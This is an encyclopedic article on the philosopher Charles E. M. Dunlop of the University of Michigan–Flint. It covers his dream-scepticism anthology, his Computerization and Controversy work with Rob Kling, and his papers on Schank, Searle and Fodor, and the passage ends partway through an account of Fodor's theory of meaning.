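# Charles E. M. Dunlop: philosopher of mind and computing at the University of Michigan–Flint

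## Education, university posts and early work on dreaming, 1965 to 1989

The philosopher Charles E. M. Dunlop joined the University of Michigan–Flint in 1972 and is now professor emeritus there. Much of his published work is in the philosophy of mind, the study of what minds, thoughts and experiences are and how they relate to the physical world. He edited *Computerization and Controversy* (1991) with Rob Kling and wrote the *Glossary of Cognitive Science* (1993) with James H. Fetzer.

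Computerization is the adoption of computer systems by organizations and societies, including the social choices this involves. A company that moves its personnel files onto a computer, for example, has to decide who may read them and whose job will change. Cognitive science is the joint study of thinking by psychology, computer science, linguistics, neuroscience and philosophy. *Philosophy of Cognitive Science*, a course description from the University of North Carolina, dates the field's beginnings to the middle of the twentieth century.

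The main source for Dunlop's career is the bare curriculum vitae on his university web page. He took his A.B. at Stanford in 1965, with a major in English literature and a minor in philosophy, and then an M.A. (1969) and a Ph.D. (1973) in philosophy at Duke University. Before finishing the doctorate, he taught full time as an instructor at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte in 1969–70 and at Duke in 1970–71, and as a visiting assistant professor at the University of Illinois at Chicago Circle in 1971–72. Flint hired him as an assistant professor in 1972. He became an associate professor with tenure in 1977 and a full professor in 1985, and spent 1980–81 as a visiting associate professor at the University of Cincinnati.

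The end of Dunlop's career is much harder to date. He gives his present titles as David M. French Professor Emeritus and Professor of Philosophy Emeritus, but doesn't say when he received the French professorship or when he retired. The University of Michigan-Flint's *Faculty and Staff Award Recipients* lists a French professor for every second year from 2012 to 2026, but not Dunlop. If that list is complete, he received the title before 2012. His web page has a 2015 copyright line, which suggests that he had retired by then, though the text and the copyright line may have been edited at different times. Retirement dates usually appear in memoirs adopted by the university's Regents, such as the University of Michigan's *Report of Faculty Retirement* (2026) for another Flint philosopher, Jami L. Anderson, but no such memoir for Dunlop has been found.

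### The dream argument and Malcolm's reply

Dunlop's first specialty was dreaming, and in particular what dreams do to our claims to know things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dreams and Dreaming* (2015), scepticism based on dreams is traditionally the philosophical problem about dreaming that has drawn the most discussion. Its best-known version is in the *Meditations* (1641) of René Descartes. Descartes is sitting by the fire in a dressing gown with a piece of paper in his hands, and nothing could seem more certain to him. Then he recalls that he has been just as convinced of such things while lying undressed in bed. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

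1. People have had dreams that they took for waking life while the dreams lasted.
2. So whatever now convinces you that you are awake (how vivid things are, how the paper feels) could also convince you in a dream.
3. If you cannot rule out that you are dreaming, your senses do not give you knowledge that you are sitting by a fire.
4. You cannot rule it out, and so you do not know that you are sitting by a fire.

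The argument depends only on the possibility that you are dreaming now and the requirement in step 3 that knowledge rule this out. It doesn't require that you are probably dreaming or that life as a whole might be a dream.

One objection is to the move from step 1 to step 2. A very drunk man may be unable to tell that he is drunk, but it hardly follows that a sober man cannot tell that he is sober. Bernard Williams emphasized this asymmetry in his 1978 book on Descartes. Descartes gave a different answer at the end of the *Meditations*, arguing that memory connects waking events, but not dream events, with the rest of our lives. Thomas Hobbes asked him whether someone could simply dream that everything was connected. Descartes replied that the dreamer might well dream this but would see the mistake on waking, which is little help to someone who wants to know whether he has woken.

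All of this takes for granted that a dream is something a person undergoes while asleep, a run of sights, thoughts and beliefs much like waking ones but mostly false. Norman Malcolm, an American philosopher at Cornell and a former student of Ludwig Wittgenstein, rejected that assumption in a 1956 article, "Dreaming and Skepticism", and then in a short book, *Dreaming* (1959). He began by arguing that nobody can sincerely assert "I am asleep" and be right, since a person who is asserting things is not sound asleep. He then argued that nothing could show that someone sound asleep had silently made a judgment, because any behaviour that was good evidence of judging, such as answering a question, would also be evidence that the person was at least partly awake. He concluded that the idea of judging while sound asleep had no clear sense, and he extended this conclusion to thoughts, feelings and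 sensations.

Malcolm did not deny that people dream. He held that a person's sincere waking report settles what they dreamed, because we learn the word "dream" from the practice of telling dreams and have no independent way to check whether the report is right. He also refused to say that a dream is just the impression one has on waking. He thought it was a mistake to demand an account of what a dream really consists of.

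If Malcolm is right, the sceptic's argument from dreaming fails, because being deceived in a dream would require believing something false while asleep, and sleepers do not believe anything. But this conflicts with what most people think when they wake from a nightmare, which is that they were frightened a minute ago. Malcolm has to say either that they were not fully asleep or that "frightened in the dream" describes no fear that anyone felt.

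Malcolm also had to answer evidence from sleep research. In 1957 William Dement and Nathaniel Kleitman reported that sleepers woken during rapid eye movements recalled a dream about four times in five, compared with about one time in fourteen when woken at other times. The sleepers could also usually tell whether the eye movements had been going on for five minutes or fifteen. These results suggest that dreams occur during the eye movements. Malcolm replied that scientists who dated dreams this way would be using the word "dream" for a new concept. He held that the ordinary concept, unlike the new one, made it senseless to tell a man that he had dreamed all night if he woke with no impression of having dreamed.

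### The anthology and the dream papers

Dunlop collected essays from this debate in *Philosophical Essays on Dreaming*, which Cornell University Press, the press of Malcolm's university, published in 1977, the year Dunlop received tenure at Flint. The 352-page book contains fifteen essays by sixteen philosophers, none of them by Dunlop. The oldest, O. K. Bouwsma's on Descartes' scepticism about the senses, first appeared in 1945, and Daniel Dennett's "Are Dreams Experiences?" had come out only the year before the book.

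The contents follow the order of the debate fairly closely. Margaret Macdonald's paper comes after Bouwsma's. She had argued before Malcolm that the tests we use to tell illusion from reality do not apply inside a dream. R. M. Yost and Donald Kalish's reply to her is third. Malcolm's 1956 article is fourth, and A. J. Ayer's "Professor Malcolm on Dreams" comes next. Papers by John Canfield on judgments in sleep and by R. L. Caldwell on Malcolm's criterion of sleep follow soon after. Later essays, by David Pears, Frederick Siegler, Vere Chappell, Charles Landesman, Edwin Curley and others, discuss remembering and explaining dreams, and whether science can revise the concept of dreaming.

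In one of two essays that challenge the basis of Malcolm's position, Charles Chihara and Jerry Fodor attacked his theory of meaning. Following his reading of Wittgenstein, Malcolm held that a word for a mental state must be tied to an outward criterion, a sign that settles, by the meaning of the word, whether the state is present. Chihara and Fodor replied that we often have good reason to believe in things that no such sign defines. A physicist who sees a track in a cloud chamber infers that a particle passed through because the particle is part of the best overall explanation of the track and of much else, even though the track does not define "particle". Similarly, an experience during the night could be the best explanation of a person's morning report, their eye movements and everything else we know about sleepers, without any one of these serving as the criterion. This seems the most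 damaging of the objections to Malcolm, because it accepts his facts about how we learn the word "dream" but denies that anything follows from them about what dreams can be.

Dennett thought Malcolm's argument was bad but that his conclusion might still turn out to be partly true. He described a dream in which he searched at length for a neighbour's goat. When he found the goat it bleated, and the bleat merged with the buzz of an alarm clock that he had not used for months. The puzzle was how the dream could have led up to a sound that had not yet occurred. One possibility is that he never experienced the search at all. The brain might compose dreams unconsciously and store them, and a noise at the moment of waking might cause the sleeper to "remember" one with a suitable ending. Dennett did not claim that this happens, only that such a theory would fit the reports as well as the ordinary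 view does, and that deciding between them is a job for a future science of sleep and memory. He therefore treated Malcolm's conclusion as a hypothesis that could be false, rather than as a truth about the word "dream".

Some of that science arrived soon after the anthology. Keith Hearne in England and Stephen LaBerge in California asked people who know that they are dreaming while they dream to signal by moving their eyes in an agreed pattern. They did so while recordings of their brain and muscle activity showed that they were asleep. A follower of Malcolm can still insist that anyone who signals is not *sound* asleep, but then the thesis looks true only because its defenders accept no evidence against it. Scepticism, the volume's other large subject, is harder to settle by experiment, since a sceptic can always ask whether the experiment itself was a dream.

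No review of the anthology has surfaced, and its early reception is unknown. The field was small. Sutton still calls the topic a "severely underdeveloped area of study" in *Dreaming*, a survey chapter for students of the philosophy of psychology.

Dunlop published three short papers of his own on dreaming, before and after the anthology. His page lists their titles, journals and page numbers but has no summaries, so this account covers their subjects but not their conclusions. "Performatives and Dream Skepticism" (1974) is a three-page note in *Philosophical Studies*. A performative is an utterance that performs an act, as saying "I promise" makes a promise, and the title connects that idea with the sceptic's question. "Belief in Dreams" (1978), four pages in the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy*, is about whether dreamers believe what they dream. If I dream that a bear is chasing me,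 I may believe that a bear is chasing me, or I may only dream that I believe it. In the second case my dreams contain no false beliefs, and Descartes' worry would need restating even if Malcolm was wrong about everything else. "Dreams, Skepticism, and Scientific Research" (1978), eleven pages in *Philosophia*, discusses the sceptical problem alongside the kind of laboratory work that had troubled Malcolm.

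A related 1977 article on Keith Lehrer and Brian Ellis discusses incorrigibility, the supposed impossibility of being wrong about certain things, of which one's own present experiences are the usual example. Dunlop continued to write about Malcolm after the dream papers, publishing a thirteen-page critical study of Malcolm's essay collection *Thought and Knowledge* in 1981. Only one work from these years is far from these topics, a 1975 article on *anamnesis* in Plato's *Phaedo*, the doctrine that learning is the recollection of what the soul already knew.

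### From philosophy of mind to computer science

In the early 1980s, the titles of Dunlop's papers shift from what we can know toward what minds are. In 1983 he published a five-page discussion of Jaegwon Kim's "supervenient mind". The mental supervenes on the physical if two things cannot differ mentally without also differing physically. This claim lets philosophers tie minds to brains without defining one in terms of the other. In 1984 he published a nineteen-page article in *Synthese* on Wittgenstein's treatment of sensation and of "seeing-as", as when someone sees a drawing first as a duck and then as a rabbit, although its lines have not changed.

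Dunlop's list of articles then has a six-year gap. Midway through it, in 1987, he earned an M.S. in computer science at Wright State University in Ohio, two years after becoming a full professor of philosophy. Paragon House, the publisher of his glossary, describes the degree as "computer science and artificial intelligence", but his own page lists only computer science. He stayed at Wright State for 1987–88 as a visiting assistant professor of computer science, a junior rank for a full professor, and in 1989 he went to the University of Waikato in New Zealand as a visiting lecturer in philosophy. He has left no public account of why he retrained, but nearly everything he lists from 1990 onward concerns either computers in society or whether thinking is something like computing.

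Dunlop lists his teaching interests as cognitive science and philosophy of mind, social aspects of computing, epistemology (the theory of knowledge), philosophical analysis, and ancient Greek philosophy. Only the first two are also among his current research interests. These are fields rather than courses, and no syllabus or catalogue entry has been found that shows which courses he taught at Flint or whether any of them was devoted to social aspects of computing.

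Dunlop's memberships, all undated, are also split between the two disciplines. He belonged to the American Philosophical Association and to the Association for Computing Machinery, the main US professional society for computer scientists. He sat on the editorial board of *Studies in Cognitive Systems*, a book series, and was an associate of *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, a journal that prints long articles with many short replies from other researchers. He was also a member of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, which computer scientists in California had started in the early 1980s because they feared the military's dependence on computers, especially in its nuclear forces. The group later campaigned about privacy and working conditions as well.

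## Work with Rob Kling on the social effects of computing, 1991 to 2000

Four years after Dunlop earned his computer science degree, he and Rob Kling published a large anthology on computers and society. Kling was a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, who had spent nearly two decades studying how city governments, welfare agencies and manufacturers used their computers. In *On Rob Kling*, Robbin and Day call him the central figure in social informatics, the study of computing together with the people and organizations around it.

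### The anthology

Academic Press published *Computerization and Controversy: Value Conflicts and Social Choices* in March 1991. Kling (1991) announced it on an internet mailing list that April, describing a book of 758 pages and over 50 articles. Most of the articles were reprints, but at least six authors wrote new essays for it. Academic Press intended the book mainly for third- and fourth-year university courses on computing and society, according to the description sent to booksellers (*Computerization and Controversy*, 1991).

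The book's contributors disagree widely about computing. They include John Sculley, then chairman of Apple, and Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the early conversation program ELIZA and later became a critic of artificial intelligence. The book also includes Edward Feigenbaum, who promoted programs that imitate expert judgement, and Wendell Berry, a farmer and essayist who explains why he is not going to buy a computer.

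The book has seven sections, on utopian hopes, economics and organizations, work, electronic communities, privacy and social control, security and reliability, and professional ethics. Some of the disputes are about facts, such as whether computers make organizations more productive, and whether electronic mail creates new communities or weakens close relationships. Others are about what people ought to do, such as whether computer scientists should accept military funding, and how much risk is tolerable in a hospital's computer systems. Another dispute is about who is to blame for computer abuse. Kling thought that organizations, and not only "hackers", were responsible for a significant share of it.

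Each section opens with an essay in which the editors set out the main disagreements, place the articles within them and point to further research. They also criticize their own contributors, which is unusual in a textbook.

### Technological utopianism

The opening essay of the first section is about people's hopes for computers. Kling posted part of it to a Usenet discussion group in *Alvin Toffler and Technological Utopianism* (1991), calling it "my comments". Much of the wording was already in his solo paper, *Reading "all about" computerization* (1990). The paper's "I am particularly interested" became "We are particularly interested" in the book. Both editors signed the essay, so its views belong to both, but there is no basis for crediting any of it to Dunlop alone. In a later version of the paper, Kling thanked Dunlop, among others, for discussions that sharpened its ideas.

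The editors use "technological utopianism" to mean a kind of analysis in which the use of some technology is the main thing that makes possible the good society the writer envisions. The technology could be computing, but it could also be nuclear power, or the low-energy, low-impact technology that many opponents of nuclear power prefer. The editors don't apply the term to devices, such as a pocket computer that understands speech, though people sometimes call these "utopian gadgets".

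The editors criticize utopian writers for exaggerating how likely and how easy the desired changes are, and for often distorting social situations to fit the story. A reader who accepts the ideal may then also accept the forecast. The editors do not object to utopian ideals themselves. They point out that the United States began from premises that were utopian in the 1700s, such as the equality of all men, and that such visions give people hope and a sense of direction.

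Their main example is *The Third Wave* (1980), a best seller by the journalist Alvin Toffler. Toffler described history as a series of waves driven by technology. The second wave turned agricultural societies into industrial ones, and the third, which he linked to computers and microelectronics, was now replacing industrial society. The editors quote at length his account of small computers spreading through every branch factory and sales office, then into homes, and then as chips into nearly everything people make. He also describes machines starting to communicate with each other and people conversing with an "intelligent environment".

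The editors first object to Toffler's prose. He coined terms such as "infosphere", "electronic cottage" and "prosumer", which make a guess about the future sound like a description of something that already exists. He wrote that the work of building a new civilization was "racing forward on many levels at once", which is exciting but doesn't explain who would gain or lose. The chapter has a single paragraph on the possible problems of computerization.

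The editors also object to Toffler's choice of evidence. He illustrated the new infosphere with The Source, a commercial messaging service with thousands of subscribers. The editors reply that far more Americans got their information from television, where the news came in slices of 30 to 90 seconds. There was also some evidence that functional illiteracy was rising, and a large part of the population had trouble with the instruction manuals for their cars and microwave ovens.

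The point about literacy is weaker than the rest. The editors concede that television probably did not cause the problem, and a country can have many poor readers and a dense computer network at the same time. Toffler's passage forecast the technology well, since most household appliances now contain processors and people talk to machines. But the editors disputed only his claim that this technology would lead to a better civilization, which he supported mostly with enthusiasm.

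Dunlop and Kling made a similar complaint about Sculley's article. Sculley argued that printing had catalysed the Renaissance and that computers with hypermedia, simulation and artificial intelligence could do something comparable for education. A review of *Computerization and Controversy* in the ProQuest database quotes their reply that such pieces rest on "a vastly oversimplified history". The reviewer added that Sculley may have had a financial incentive.

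Technological anti-utopianism is the same style of analysis, except that some broad family of technologies brings about a relentlessly harsh society. Kling's example is George Orwell's *1984*. The editors see some value in such warnings, as they do in utopian hopes. Kling preferred social realism, in which a writer observes how people use computer systems in workplaces and reasons from those observations.

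King (2004), in *Rob Kling and the Irvine School*, describes a good example from Kling's fieldwork. In 1974 Kling went to Chattanooga, Tennessee, to study a much-praised system for tracking welfare clients across many separate agencies so that none would be overlooked. The system met its specifications, but social workers seldom used it. The agencies valued their independence, which the system threatened, and they could protect it simply by ignoring the system. A description of the software alone would not have revealed this. Kling thought that studies of this kind portray a more ambiguous world than utopian writing does and have less power over readers' imaginations. He expected utopian writing to dominate popular and professional discussion throughout the 1990s.

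### The paper on white-collar work

Dunlop and Kling applied the same approach to office work in *Controversies about computerization and the character of white collar worklife* (1993), a 29-page article in the journal *The Information Society*. Their arguments are easiest to follow in a draft that Kling posted to Usenet, *Key Controversies About Computerization and White Collar Worklife* (Kling and Dunlop 1992), though the printed wording may differ. In the draft, they say they have not tried to resolve the controversies, but admit that their own beliefs shaped the choice of topics and examples. In practice they do take sides, usually against whichever writer thinks that computers have only one possible effect.

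They begin the discussion of control with the designers of groupware, software that lets a group share messages, documents and calendars. Many of these designers wrote as if work groups were naturally cooperative. Pelle Ehn, a specialist in systems design, had argued at a 1988 conference that all group work requires cooperation. Kling had replied that most workplaces are much less coercive than chain gangs but not limitlessly cooperative. A shared calendar makes it easier for a manager's secretary to schedule meetings, but only if everyone else keeps their own calendar up to date, and most professionals won't keep inconveniencing themselves for that. Christine Bullen and John Bennett found much the same in groups that had bought such software. People valued electronic mail most and often found the other features hard to use or not worth the effort.

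Writers on the other side thought that managers would use computers to tighten their control over workers. Abbe Mowshowitz argued that office automation extended factory discipline first to clerks and then to professionals. Andrew Clement feared that personal computers, which workers had welcomed as tools of independence, would be Trojan horses, because companies would connect them to central systems and use those systems to extend managerial control.

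Kling and Dunlop accept that central systems make tighter control possible but question whether they make it necessary. Electronic mail also needs a shared system, yet some analysts hoped it would let workers get around rigid procedures. Kling and Dunlop think Clement and Mowshowitz make an anti-utopian version of Toffler's mistake by treating all organizations as alike. The reply is fair but limited. Much of Clement's argument still holds, because if a system allows close control and managers want it, it hardly helps workers that the technology didn't require it.

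Many of these fears drew on Harry Braverman's 1974 theory that capitalism drives owners and managers to keep increasing their control over workers. More control lets them cut labour costs, for example by reducing the skill a job needs so that lower-paid workers can do it. The draft reports several objections from Braverman's critics. They say he treats workers as passive, although industrial sociologists had documented how skilfully workers undermine incentive schemes and monitoring. They also say he overlooks managers who try to raise productivity by offering more responsibility and better pay and by improving morale.

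Judith Perrolle, a contributor to the anthology, had applied Braverman's theory of deskilling to professional jobs. Her example was the application generator, a tool that simplifies programming enough for a clerk on $20,000 a year to do work that had needed a university-trained programmer on $40,000. She expected expert systems to do the same to other professions. Kling and Dunlop answer with the spreadsheet, which had helped sell personal computers to businesses and mostly opened up new work for professionals, and sometimes for their assistants. They also point out that whether work is deskilled depends on whose job it is compared with. Work on routine legal documents might bore a lawyer but fascinate a secretary who had typed letters and wanted to become a paralegal.

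They then report a study by Wanda Orlikowski that supports Perrolle. She observed a large consulting firm whose software tools forced its staff to design systems in a fixed order. The firm spent less on training recruits than before and billed their work at higher multiples. The recruits liked the tools, with their windows and menus, and did not realize that their jobs now took less skill than before. Asking workers whether they are satisfied may therefore not settle the question.

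### Monitoring and work at home

Defenders of electronic monitoring argued that managers have a right to know how well people are working, and need new ways to find out when the work is on changing screens instead of in stacks of paper. Critics answered that a supervisor who walks around the office can talk with people and learn about their difficulties, while one who counts keystrokes from a distance is constantly judging them. Kling and Dunlop give most credit to Paul Attewell, who asked when monitoring would be worth a manager's trouble. A manager whose staff invest millions of dollars will care much more about the quality of their decisions than about a few thousand dollars of salary. There is more reason for monitoring when labour is the main cost and staff can't make catastrophic mistakes. Attewell concluded that practical conditions weighed against computer surveillance in the vast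 majority of workplaces.

They add that people other than supervisors also monitor work. Kling and Suzanne Iacono studied inventory systems in manufacturing firms and found that information also moved sideways and upwards, and that people in one department used it to hold people in another to the organization's norms.

Toffler was also enthusiastic about work at home, which he called the electronic cottage. Supporters hoped that it would reduce traffic and give parents more time with their children. Kling and Dunlop, who both did much of their reading and writing at home, were less enthusiastic. Neighbours and the refrigerator can be distracting, and parents who stay home with small children often get much less done. People who are rarely in the office may also miss promotions. Margrethe Olson's study of computer professionals working full time at home found lower job satisfaction and less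 commitment to the organization.

They noted that no large firm had a large share of its full-time staff working at home, and thought the main reason was control, since it is easier to see that people are at their desks from nine to five than to write a contract for each week's work. Some high-technology firms whose marketers promised a bountiful future refused to let many of their own professionals work at home even part of the time. Because they saw control as the main obstacle, they doubted that better video conferencing would remove it.

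They left open whether many organizations would ever let employees work at home one to three days a week. Many now do, but the change required a pandemic as well as better conferencing.

### Support, design and new forms of work

Much of the draft is about more mundane trouble. Les Gasser had studied what he called anomalies, cases where a computer system doesn't behave as people expect. For example, in 1990 Massachusetts billed the town of Princeton one cent in interest on a ten-cent underpayment of tax, at a cost of several dollars in staff time and computing. The program was probably working as designed. Gasser held that better equipment can reduce anomalies but not eliminate them, and Kling and Dunlop think this may help explain why computers often raise productivity less than people hope.

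Poor support makes working with computers harder. In one case, managers described new systems as "super typewriters" that needed no special training, and they were badly wrong. Learning a $150 program might take $500 worth of an employee's working time, which many managers thought too expensive. People in groups with well-developed training and consulting reported better working lives, but this is only a correlation, since well-run groups may be better in many other ways.

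Kling and Dunlop are least neutral about who should design the systems. They write that design strategies that give users little say are "paternalistic at best and oppressive at worst". In Norway the law required employers to tell unionized workers about planned systems early and give them places on design committees. Kling and Dunlop like the idea but see its limits. People with weak technical skills can struggle on a committee dominated by managers and engineers. Participation also works best with perhaps fewer than 50 users, and an airline reservation system has thousands.

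Kling and Dunlop are also cautious about Shoshana Zuboff's ideas, which had attracted great interest through her book on computers at work. Zuboff distinguished automating a job, where a machine replaces human activity, from "informating" it, where the machine also produces information that makes the work visible in a new way. In the best case she reported, operators in a paper plant could see for the first time what each batch cost as they made it, and they experimented with the controls and cut costs significantly. Then the middle managers, whom the project's initiators had bypassed, tried to share the credit and brought in policies that limited the system's use. Kling and Dunlop accept the case as a great illustration of her idea but ask how anyone would informate the job of a person who types legal contracts. They think writers on the subject were more interested in inspiring managers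 than in finding the concept's limits.

### Reviews, the second edition and "Computer Ethics"

Reviewers liked the editors' contributions to the anthology. The ProQuest reviewer found the book "weighty" in several senses but easier to read than its range suggested, and praised the editors for explaining philosophical and historical ideas fully and for their willingness to criticize contributors. The reviewer's reservations were about individual articles, including Sculley's and, to a lesser extent, Berry's. Tom Forester, writing in *The Australian*, thought the readings well chosen and well arranged for teaching. His comment comes from the publisher's page for the second edition, Kling's *Computerization and Controversy* (1996), which includes only favourable extracts and is therefore a poor guide to what critics disliked.

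The second edition has 78 articles in eight sections and names Kling as sole editor. No known source explains Dunlop's absence. The new material was close to Kling's own research. In his sole-authored section essay, *The Centrality of Organizations in the Computerization of Society* (1996), Kling discussed a consulting firm that had installed Lotus Notes so that its staff could share what they knew. Many junior consultants were reluctant to use Notes because they were competing for a few partnerships and had little reason to share the expertise that set them apart. Kling left Irvine for Indiana University the same year.

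Dunlop returned to the subject in an encyclopedia entry, "Computer Ethics" (2000), but its text has not been found. The anthology's last section suggests what he and Kling had thought students should read on professional ethics. According to *Bibliography (Computers, Information and Ethics)*, the section included John Ladd's framework for moral responsibility in computing, Kling's article on organizations as perpetrators of computer abuse, and the Association for Computing Machinery's code of conduct.

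## Work with James Fetzer and papers on minds and computation, 1990 to 2006

Dunlop published three papers on the nature of thought. The first, on the artificial intelligence researcher Roger Schank, appeared in 1990, the year before the anthology with Kling. The second, in 2000, was about the philosopher John Searle, and the third, in 2004, was about Jerry Fodor. Dunlop had reprinted Fodor's attack on Malcolm in 1977.

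All three papers relate to intentionality, the property of being about something. A wish for rain, for example, is about rain. Stones are not about anything, and it is not obvious how a brain, which is also a physical object, can have states that are.

### The language of thought

Fodor's explanation starts from the hypothesis that people think in an inner language, often known as Mentalese, which isn't English or any other language that people speak. On this hypothesis, thinking is computation on mental representations that have the structure of sentences. Fodor also argued that the inner language is innate. David Chalmers summarizes Fodor's 1975 book on the subject in *Part 2* of his annotated bibliography of the philosophy of mind.

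On this view, someone who believes that John loves Mary has a sentence in the head, with symbols for John, Mary and loving in a certain order. The same symbols in another order make up the thought that Mary loves John. Fodor thought this explained why anyone who can think the first thought can also think the second.

The hypothesis would also explain how a physical thing can reason. A computer can get from "It is raining and it is cold" to "It is raining" by responding to the shapes and positions of the symbols, even if it has no information about weather. If thoughts are sentences in the brain, the brain could do the same. But this doesn't explain what makes one symbol stand for John and another for Mary, and Fodor needed a separate theory for that.

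### Schank's conceptual dependency

Schank, who worked at Stanford and then at Yale, wanted computers to understand ordinary English. His scheme, conceptual dependency, translates sentences into structures built from a few primitive acts, eleven in the best-known version. One of them, ATRANS, is the transfer of an abstract relation such as possession. Another, PTRANS, is the movement of a thing from one place to another. For "John gave Mary a book" the structure is roughly:

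- act: transfer of possession (ATRANS)
- actor: John
- object: the book
- from: John
- to: Mary

"Mary was given a book by John" has a different grammatical subject but yields the same structure, because it describes the same event. "Mary bought a book from John" yields two transfers, of the book to Mary and of money to John, with a link showing that each happened because of the other.

The translation makes inference easier. After a transfer of possession, the recipient has the thing and the previous holder doesn't. A programmer can state this rule once, for ATRANS, to cover giving, selling and stealing. In the 1970s Schank's group built MARGIE, a program that drew looser conclusions. Given the sentence "John gave Mary an aspirin", it concluded that Mary was sick and that John believed she wanted an aspirin.

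In *Conceptual dependency as the language of thought*, Dunlop (1990) treated Schank's conceptual dependency scheme as a version of the language of thought hypothesis. According to the paper's abstract, Schank takes seriously the idea that understanding a sentence involves mapping it into an internal representation whose syntax makes it suitable for computation. Dunlop assessed the scheme as a possible model of part of cognition and concluded that it faces some of the same difficulties as Fodor's account.

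The abstract does not list these difficulties, but a famous one affects both theories. The label ATRANS means something to a programmer who knows what it abbreviates, but the program would run the same way if the label were X47. Schank's structures alone therefore cannot explain how thoughts come to be about books and people. Searle had raised this objection in "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980), using Schank's programs as his example. He imagined himself in a room, following English instructions for matching Chinese characters with one another. People outside might mistake his written answers for a Chinese speaker's, though he would not understand a word of them.

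Another familiar problem is a regress. If people understand English by translating it into an inner code, the theory still has to explain how they understand the code, and a further translation would only raise the same question again. Fodor replied that a brain only has to operate on Mentalese, as a computer operates on its machine code, without understanding it. This stops the regress but doesn't explain what the symbols mean. Dunlop may have had other difficulties in mind, and his verdict is milder than a refutation. Schank's structures could resemble the way people remember what they read even if they don't explain meaning.

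### James Fetzer and the glossary

James H. Fetzer, a philosopher of science at the University of Minnesota, Duluth, reprinted the Schank paper in his 1991 collection *Epistemology and Cognition*. The collection was part of Studies in Cognitive Systems, a series that Fetzer edited, with Dunlop on its board. Fetzer was also the founding editor of the journal *Minds and Machines*. Dunlop lists three reviews published there. The first, in the opening volume, was of J. Christopher Maloney's *The Mundane Matter of the Mental Language*, which defends the language of thought.

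Dunlop and Fetzer's *Glossary of Cognitive Science* (1993) belonged to a series of small reference books for students and general readers. According to Paragon House, it has 433 entries of 25 to 250 words each on terms from artificial intelligence, cognitive psychology, linguistics and philosophy. It also has short accounts of the work of important figures in the field. Fetzer and Robert Almeder wrote a companion glossary on epistemology and the philosophy of science.

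The publisher's description defines the subject of cognitive science as intentional thought in humans, other animals and machines, which assumes that machines could have such thought. Fetzer denied that digital computers have it, and later published a book called *Computers and Cognition: Why Minds Are Not Machines*. He held that a thing has a mind if it can take one thing to stand for another, and that the symbols in a computer stand for something only to the people who use it. Dunlop's doubts about Schank fit this view well enough, but writing a glossary with Fetzer did not commit him to it.

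### Searle's account of unconscious states

Searle thought that nobody could explain intentionality without consciousness. In *Consciousness, explanatory inversion, and cognitive science* (1990), he argued that every unconscious intentional state must be accessible to consciousness, at least in principle. He called this the Connection Principle.

Searle's argument relies on what he called aspectual shape. People always think of a thing under some aspect. Water is H2O, but someone who has never heard of the formula can want a glass of water without wanting a glass of H2O. The two desires are for the same substance but differ in aspectual shape. In his view, this difference exists from the first-person point of view. An observer who watches the person drink or examines the person's neurons will find nothing that by itself makes the desire one for water rather than for H2O.

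This causes trouble for unconscious states. A sleeping woman still believes that Paris is in France, but Searle thinks that only neurons and their activity are then present in her head. Her belief must have a first-person shape while consisting entirely of third-person facts. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle tried to reconcile the two by saying that an unconscious belief is a brain state that can cause the corresponding conscious thought. David Smith (1999) reads him the same way in *John Searle*, a chapter of a book on Freud, and calls such states "derivatively mental".

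In *Searle's unconscious mind* (2000), Dunlop argued that this solution fails. According to the abstract, it implies that unconscious states lack the aspectual shape they need to play a role in psychological explanation.

The abstract gives no example, but suppose a man forgets his brother's birthday, and we explain this by his unconscious resentment of his brother. The explanation works only if he resents this person *as his brother*. He might also be grateful to the anonymous donor who paid for his schooling, without knowing that the donor is his brother. On Searle's account, when the man forgot, his brain contained only neural activity that could have caused a conscious, resentful thought about his brother. The aspect our explanation needs belongs to that conscious thought, which never occurred, so it is hard to see how it could have made him forget.

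Searle replies in the same book that we call a liquid poison because of what it would do to someone who drank it, even while it sits on the shelf. Unconscious beliefs, he argues, can be real in the same way, as capacities of the brain. This seems a good answer to the charge that unconscious states, as Searle describes them, could not exist, but it does little to show how they explain anything. A liquid's power to poison people explains why someone who drank it died. A brain state's power to cause a resentful thought would explain that thought, but not the man's forgetting. Searle could add that one brain state is responsible for both, but then the neurophysiology explains the forgetting and the aspect adds nothing to the explanation.

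Searle was happy to accept this result for much of cognitive science. Psychologists and linguists often explain vision and language by unconscious rules that nobody could become aware of. Searle wanted to replace these rules with brain mechanisms and an account of what they are good for, and he compared the change with Darwin's effect on biology. People might once have said that a plant turns its leaves toward the sun in order to survive. A biologist now says that a hormone makes the leaves turn, and that plants whose leaves turn are more likely to survive. Searle did not want to treat ordinary unconscious beliefs and desires this way, but if Dunlop is right, he may have to.

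It is unclear how fully Dunlop developed the objection. He lists the paper's pages as 123–126, which would make it a short note, but the PhilPapers index lists them as 123–148, the length of a full article.

### Fodor's theory of meaning

Fodor wanted to explain intentionality without mentioning anything mental. In *Psychosemantics* (1987) he predicted that physicists' final list of basic properties might include spin and charge but would not include aboutness. "If aboutness is real, it must be really something else", he wrote. So he tried to state the conditions under which a symbol in the brain means *horse* without using words like "means" or "believes".

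The simplest idea is that a symbol means whatever causes it. Let HORSE be the Mentalese symbol for horses. Horses cause it, but so does a cow that someone mistakes for a horse on a foggy evening. The theory must then explain why HORSE means *horse* and not *horse or cow in the fog*. If it had the second meaning, the person looking at the cow would have made no mistake. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, and any theory that cannot solve it cannot account for false beliefs.

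Fodor's solution is known as asymmetric dependence. Following the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, we can say that HORSE means *horse* if:

1. It is a law that horses cause HORSE.
2. If anything else causes HORSE, it does so only because horses do, and horses do not cause HORSE because it does.
3. The dependence holds at a given time and is not a matter of which connection came first.

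In the example, the cow causes HORSE only because the person takes it for a horse and horses cause HORSE. Cows would therefore stop causing HORSE if horses did, but horses would still cause it if cows stopped, perhaps because the fog lifted for good. This makes the link with horses the basic one, and applying HORSE to the cow an error.

The third condition deals with cases like Pavlov's dogs. They salivated at a bell only because they had first salivated at food, but their salivation was not a thought about food.

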